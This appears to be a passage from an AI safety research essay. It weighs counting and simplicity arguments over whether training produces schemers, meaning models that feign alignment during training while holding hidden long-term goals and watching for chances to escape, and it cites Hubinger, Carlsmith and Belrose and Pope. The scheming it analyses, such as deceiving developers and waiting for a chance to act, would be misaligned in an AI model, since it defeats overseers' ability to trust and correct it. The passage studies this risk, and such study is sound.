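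Experiments with random rewards have made some of the most striking evidence for generalisation hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem with a correct answer, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 26.0 points. Rewards assigned by coin flip raised the score by 21.4 points, so most of the 26.0-point gain may have had nothing to do with what the model learned from that problem. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families. Measuring generalisation from reinforcement learning requires comparing it with training on uninformative rewards as well as with supervised training.

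Most of these runs were also short. The reinforcement-learning runs on language models in *RL's Razor* made one pass through the training prompts, those in *Retaining by Doing* made two, and the main runs with random rewards lasted 300 steps. In the three-answer calculation, most of the drift away from the original proportions came after the reward had nearly levelled off. A short run could therefore end close to $\pi^*$ even if a longer one would move away from it. One could test this by continuing GRPO long after the reward stops rising and checking whether the right answers keep the proportions they had in the starting model.

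## What a simplicity bias would imply about scheming

If further tests showed that policy-gradient training favours simple policies as strongly as SGD favours simple classifiers, Belrose and Pope's parody would apply to agents too, meaning that the number of policies that score well in training would be a poor guide to which one training finds. This would settle only part of the dispute over scheming, because one of the main arguments for expecting schemers already assumes a simplicity bias.

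### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but replied that the arguments worth defending count weight settings or programs. Hubinger's example was a set of data points that lie on a line. Countless programs memorise the points, since a memorising program can do anything elsewhere. There are also countless programs for the line, even though there seems to be only one way to compute it, because one can pad the shortest program with comments and unused code.

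Programs that are exactly 1,000 bits long show how this changes the count. If the instructions for the line take 100 bits, the other 900 are free, so $2^{900}$ programs compute the line. If a list of the points takes 400 bits, at most $2^{600}$ programs memorise them. The freedom to do anything away from the points doesn't increase that total, because a program must use bits to specify what it does there. Using 50 bits for this allows $2^{50}$ times as many functions, but leaves each with $2^{50}$ times fewer programs. In Belrose and Pope's own example, the answers to the 992 training problems take about 14,000 bits to list, far more than the rule for addition, so a count of programs again favours the rule and predicts that the network will generalise.

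The same count can be run on schemers. Let $h$ be the number of bits needed to specify the goal that the developers want. A schemer's goal can be whatever the spare bits happen to spell out, so it costs nothing to specify. Let $m$ be the extra bits for the reasoning that leads a schemer from its own goal to good behaviour in training. Then

$$\frac{\text{programs that scheme}}{\text{programs with the intended goal}} = 2^{\,h-m} .$$

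This assumes that nearly any string of bits describes a goal and that nearly any goal gives a reason to scheme. If both hold, a bias towards short programs favours schemers whenever $h$ is larger than $m$.

Hubinger's (2022) talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* gave some grounds for the parody. It uses "deceptive alignment" to mean scheming, and it begins with a plain count of models before considering how long a description each kind of goal needs. It also cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling as evidence for the kind of training in which simplicity determines the outcome. So although Mingard and colleagues' results are evidence against counting all functions equally, this argument for scheming uses them as a premise.

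### The skeptics' answer

One of the essay's two authors replied in the comments that reasoning about Turing machines, the idealised computers that run such programs, need not carry over to neural networks. The experiments are only partial evidence that it does, because they measured the complexity of output strings from small networks, and nobody has measured the complexity of a goal.

Belrose and Pope also object to the word "simple". If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, then it just means "likely", and the intuition that paperclips are a simple thing to want is no evidence that training will produce a model that wants them. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*. He suspects that the theoretical bound on $P(f)$ may be nearly empty, because for any distribution one can choose a code that gives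 the likely outcomes short descriptions. The measurements with Lempel-Ziv complexity seem more substantive to him, because their standard of simplicity doesn't come from the network.

In another reply, a commenter asks what counting contributes once the possibilities have different weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet 0.6 is still a good guess. This is a fair objection to the name "counting argument", but it doesn't affect the calculation above, which multiplies the number of goals by the weight of each.

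Belrose and Pope's second parody targets the simplicity argument for scheming. In the parody, SGD should prefer overfitting because an overfitting network could give the same answer to every new input, which is simpler than generalising. The parody is weaker than the argument it imitates because it leaves out the 14,000 bits that such a network needs to store the training answers. A schemer doesn't have to store the right behaviour case by case, because it can work out what its developers want from its understanding of the world, as any capable model must.

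So the skeptics need another reason to think schemers are complex or hard to learn, and they offer two. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble implementing the chains of if-then reasoning involved in scheming. The second is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on subtle signs that it could escape. Neither is decisive, because a language model can spread its reasoning over many tokens, so the depth of a single pass doesn't limit its reasoning, and following ordinary instructions also requires sharp changes in output, since adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

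### Simple goals and extra reasoning

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but thinks the advantage may be very small. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters. This gives an upper estimate of how many extra parameters a complex goal needs. The estimate is too high, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to know what its developers want and pretend to be that. The models differ only in which concept guides their actions, so the relevant quantity is the number of parameters needed to point to a concept the model already has.

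Carlsmith estimates how many extra bits a model needs to point to a more complex goal by supposing that it has $2^{50}$ concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so pointing to a goal of average complexity takes at most 50 bits more than pointing to the simplest one. At one parameter per bit, that is one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model's capacity.

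However, a schemer has to do extra reasoning to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and to keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal. In Hubinger's view, this extra computation makes a schemer slower than an honest model but not more complex, because the model derives its plan each time it runs and needn't store it in the weights. Carlsmith thinks the reasoning may also need its own parameters, which would make $m$ larger than zero.

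Carlsmith then compares the extra computation scheming requires with the parameters a simpler goal saves, for a model that can take at most 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to behave well takes ten of those steps, scheming uses about 0.1 per cent of the model's computation. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 per cent of the model's parameters, even on the generous estimate that it saves a million. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning is larger than the benefit of the simpler goal, although other influences, such as when training stops, could easily outweigh both. The two percentages are hard to compare because nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to a given amount of computation under SGD. The comparison also fits poorly with models that write out their reasoning, or that can remember their decision instead of making it again each time.

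Under a strong simplicity bias, a schemer's goal could also be unrelated to its training. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, then training a model to collect gold coins should produce one that wants hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and the agents in CoinRun and the key-and-chest game learned goals closely tied to their training. A strong simplicity bias could still fit this evidence if whatever is prominent in training becomes simpler for the model to represent or pursue, but then the intended goal and the reward itself would benefit too, since both are prominent in training.

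There is another reason to be cautious about applying the supervised evidence to goals. A preference for simple functions helps a classifier because real patterns tend to be simple. Carlsmith points out that this explanation applies less readily to a model's goals, because there is usually no true goal in the world for a simple guess to match.

### How much a few bits matter

Whether a 50-bit difference matters depends on how training favors simplicity. If simpler goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion is negligible. If training resembles random sampling, with a model's probability proportional to $2^{-K}$ for a description of $K$ bits, then a model whose description is 50 bits shorter is $2^{50}$ times as likely.

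| Difference in length, $k$ | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 |
| 10 bits | about 1,000 |
| 50 bits | about $10^{15}$ |
| 10,000 bits | about $10^{3010}$ |

The stronger the case for extending the Oxford results to agents, the less reassuring Carlsmith's small numbers are. A fifty-bit difference in complexity would be overwhelming. It would favour schemers if their simpler goal saves more bits than the reasoning needed for scheming adds, and count against them otherwise.

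Nobody has measured $k$, or even established its sign. Hubinger believes training favours schemers by default, but says it is unclear whether the gap is more like 10 bits or 10,000. Published estimates of the risk differ by much less. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained by standard methods and aware of its situation. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems at 0.1 per cent or less. The two figures don't describe quite the same event, but in odds they differ by a factor of about 333, or a little over 8 bits. An argument from description length would have to be accurate to within a few bits to decide between them, and the choice of programming language alone can change a description's length by more than that.

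The formula $2^{-K}$ is also an idealisation, since the bound on $P(f)$ allows simple functions to be rare. Even a measured $k$ would give only a rough idea of the odds.

### When seeking resources is the simpler policy

Elliott and colleagues describe another way in which simplicity could favour a dangerous policy. An agent trained in many recognisable environments gets the most reward by identifying each one and tailoring its actions to it. Resources and control are useful in many of these environments, so a policy that always tries to gain them may be simpler to represent than many tailored policies. Their posterior could then give it more weight even though it gets less reward.

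By their free-energy formula, if the resource-seeking policy's local learning coefficient (LLC) is lower by 100, the posterior gives it more probability after 100,000 trajectories as long as its regret is higher by less than about 0.012. After ten million trajectories, that limit falls to about 0.00016. More training would therefore tend to remove such a policy, provided that seeking resources reduces reward. The suggestion is speculative, since their gridworld had no resources to gather.

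Unlike this agent, a successful schemer gives up no reward in training. It therefore has the same regret as an honest model, and the formula separates the two only by their difference in LLC, which matters more as data increases. If one model's LLC is lower by just 1, then after a million trajectories its region of weight space is about a million times as probable as the other's. Nobody has estimated the LLC of a schemer, so we don't know which model this would favor.

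### If the results do not extend

If policy-gradient training lacks the simplicity bias found in supervised training, the skeptics lose one reason to expect agents to generalise as classifiers do. Some skeptics rely on that reason less than others. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who also rejects the counting argument, explicitly excludes heavily agentic training from his criticism of it.

A mismatch between policy gradient and random sampling would not justify counting all high-scoring goals as equally likely. It would only show that policy gradient has biases of its own. In the bandit problems, for example, it favoured whichever good action had an early lead.

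In the comments under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, one reader argued that friendly goals fill a tiny part of almost any space of goals, unless the measure has very specific information built into it. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that a vanishingly small fraction of the possible DNA sequences for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce legs, yet it isn't hard for a selection process to produce them. The author accepts that a count provides some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny, but gives it less weight the further it is from how training works.

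If training does not match random sampling, the history of a run matters more, which Hubinger's talk calls path dependence. When path dependence is low, similar runs reach essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early in training. As evidence of this, Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues' results and networks that perform badly at arithmetic for a long time before learning the exact algorithm. When path dependence is high, similar runs can produce very different models. For example, copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised in completely different ways. Hubinger describes this variation as especially prevalent in reinforcement learning, where one run of a set-up may succeed and the next learn almost nothing.

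In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but expected schemers either way. His argument for schemers under high path dependence doesn't rely on simplicity. Early in training, a model picks up rough proxies for what its developers want, such as a crude detector for gold coins. Its world model then improves until it contains more information about the training objective than the proxies do. Training could close this gap by perfecting the proxies, but each correction brings a smaller gain than the last. It could instead give the model the goal of doing whatever its developers want, but specifying that goal correctly may also take many steps. Or it could extend the proxies into long-term goals. The model would then behave well now in order to get more gold coins later, using all its information about the objective at once. Hubinger thinks this last route is the shortest and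 brings the largest immediate gain.

Each step of that story is open to doubt. SGD makes small changes, and Carlsmith questions whether a series of them, each improving the reward, leads from an honest model to a schemer. It also matters when a model acquires its goals. Before a model understands that it is in training, a long-term goal gives it no reason to behave well, and training penalises the goal whenever it lowers reward. A model that acquires good enough goals before that point has nothing to gain from becoming a schemer. Hubinger accepts this, but expects it only when the objective is simple, such as predicting text.

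The experiments with language models don't show which path is more likely. Reinforcement learning tended to keep those models close to their starting points, which would help if pretraining leaves them with no inclination to scheme. But policy gradient can also amplify small early differences between equally rewarded behaviours, and a schemer and an honest model earn the same reward. If an inclination to scheme became dominant by chance, the reward alone would not correct it. Strong path dependence would at least give developers a chance to intervene. Hubinger suggests examining a model early in training, when it has only its rough proxies and no reason yet to hide them.
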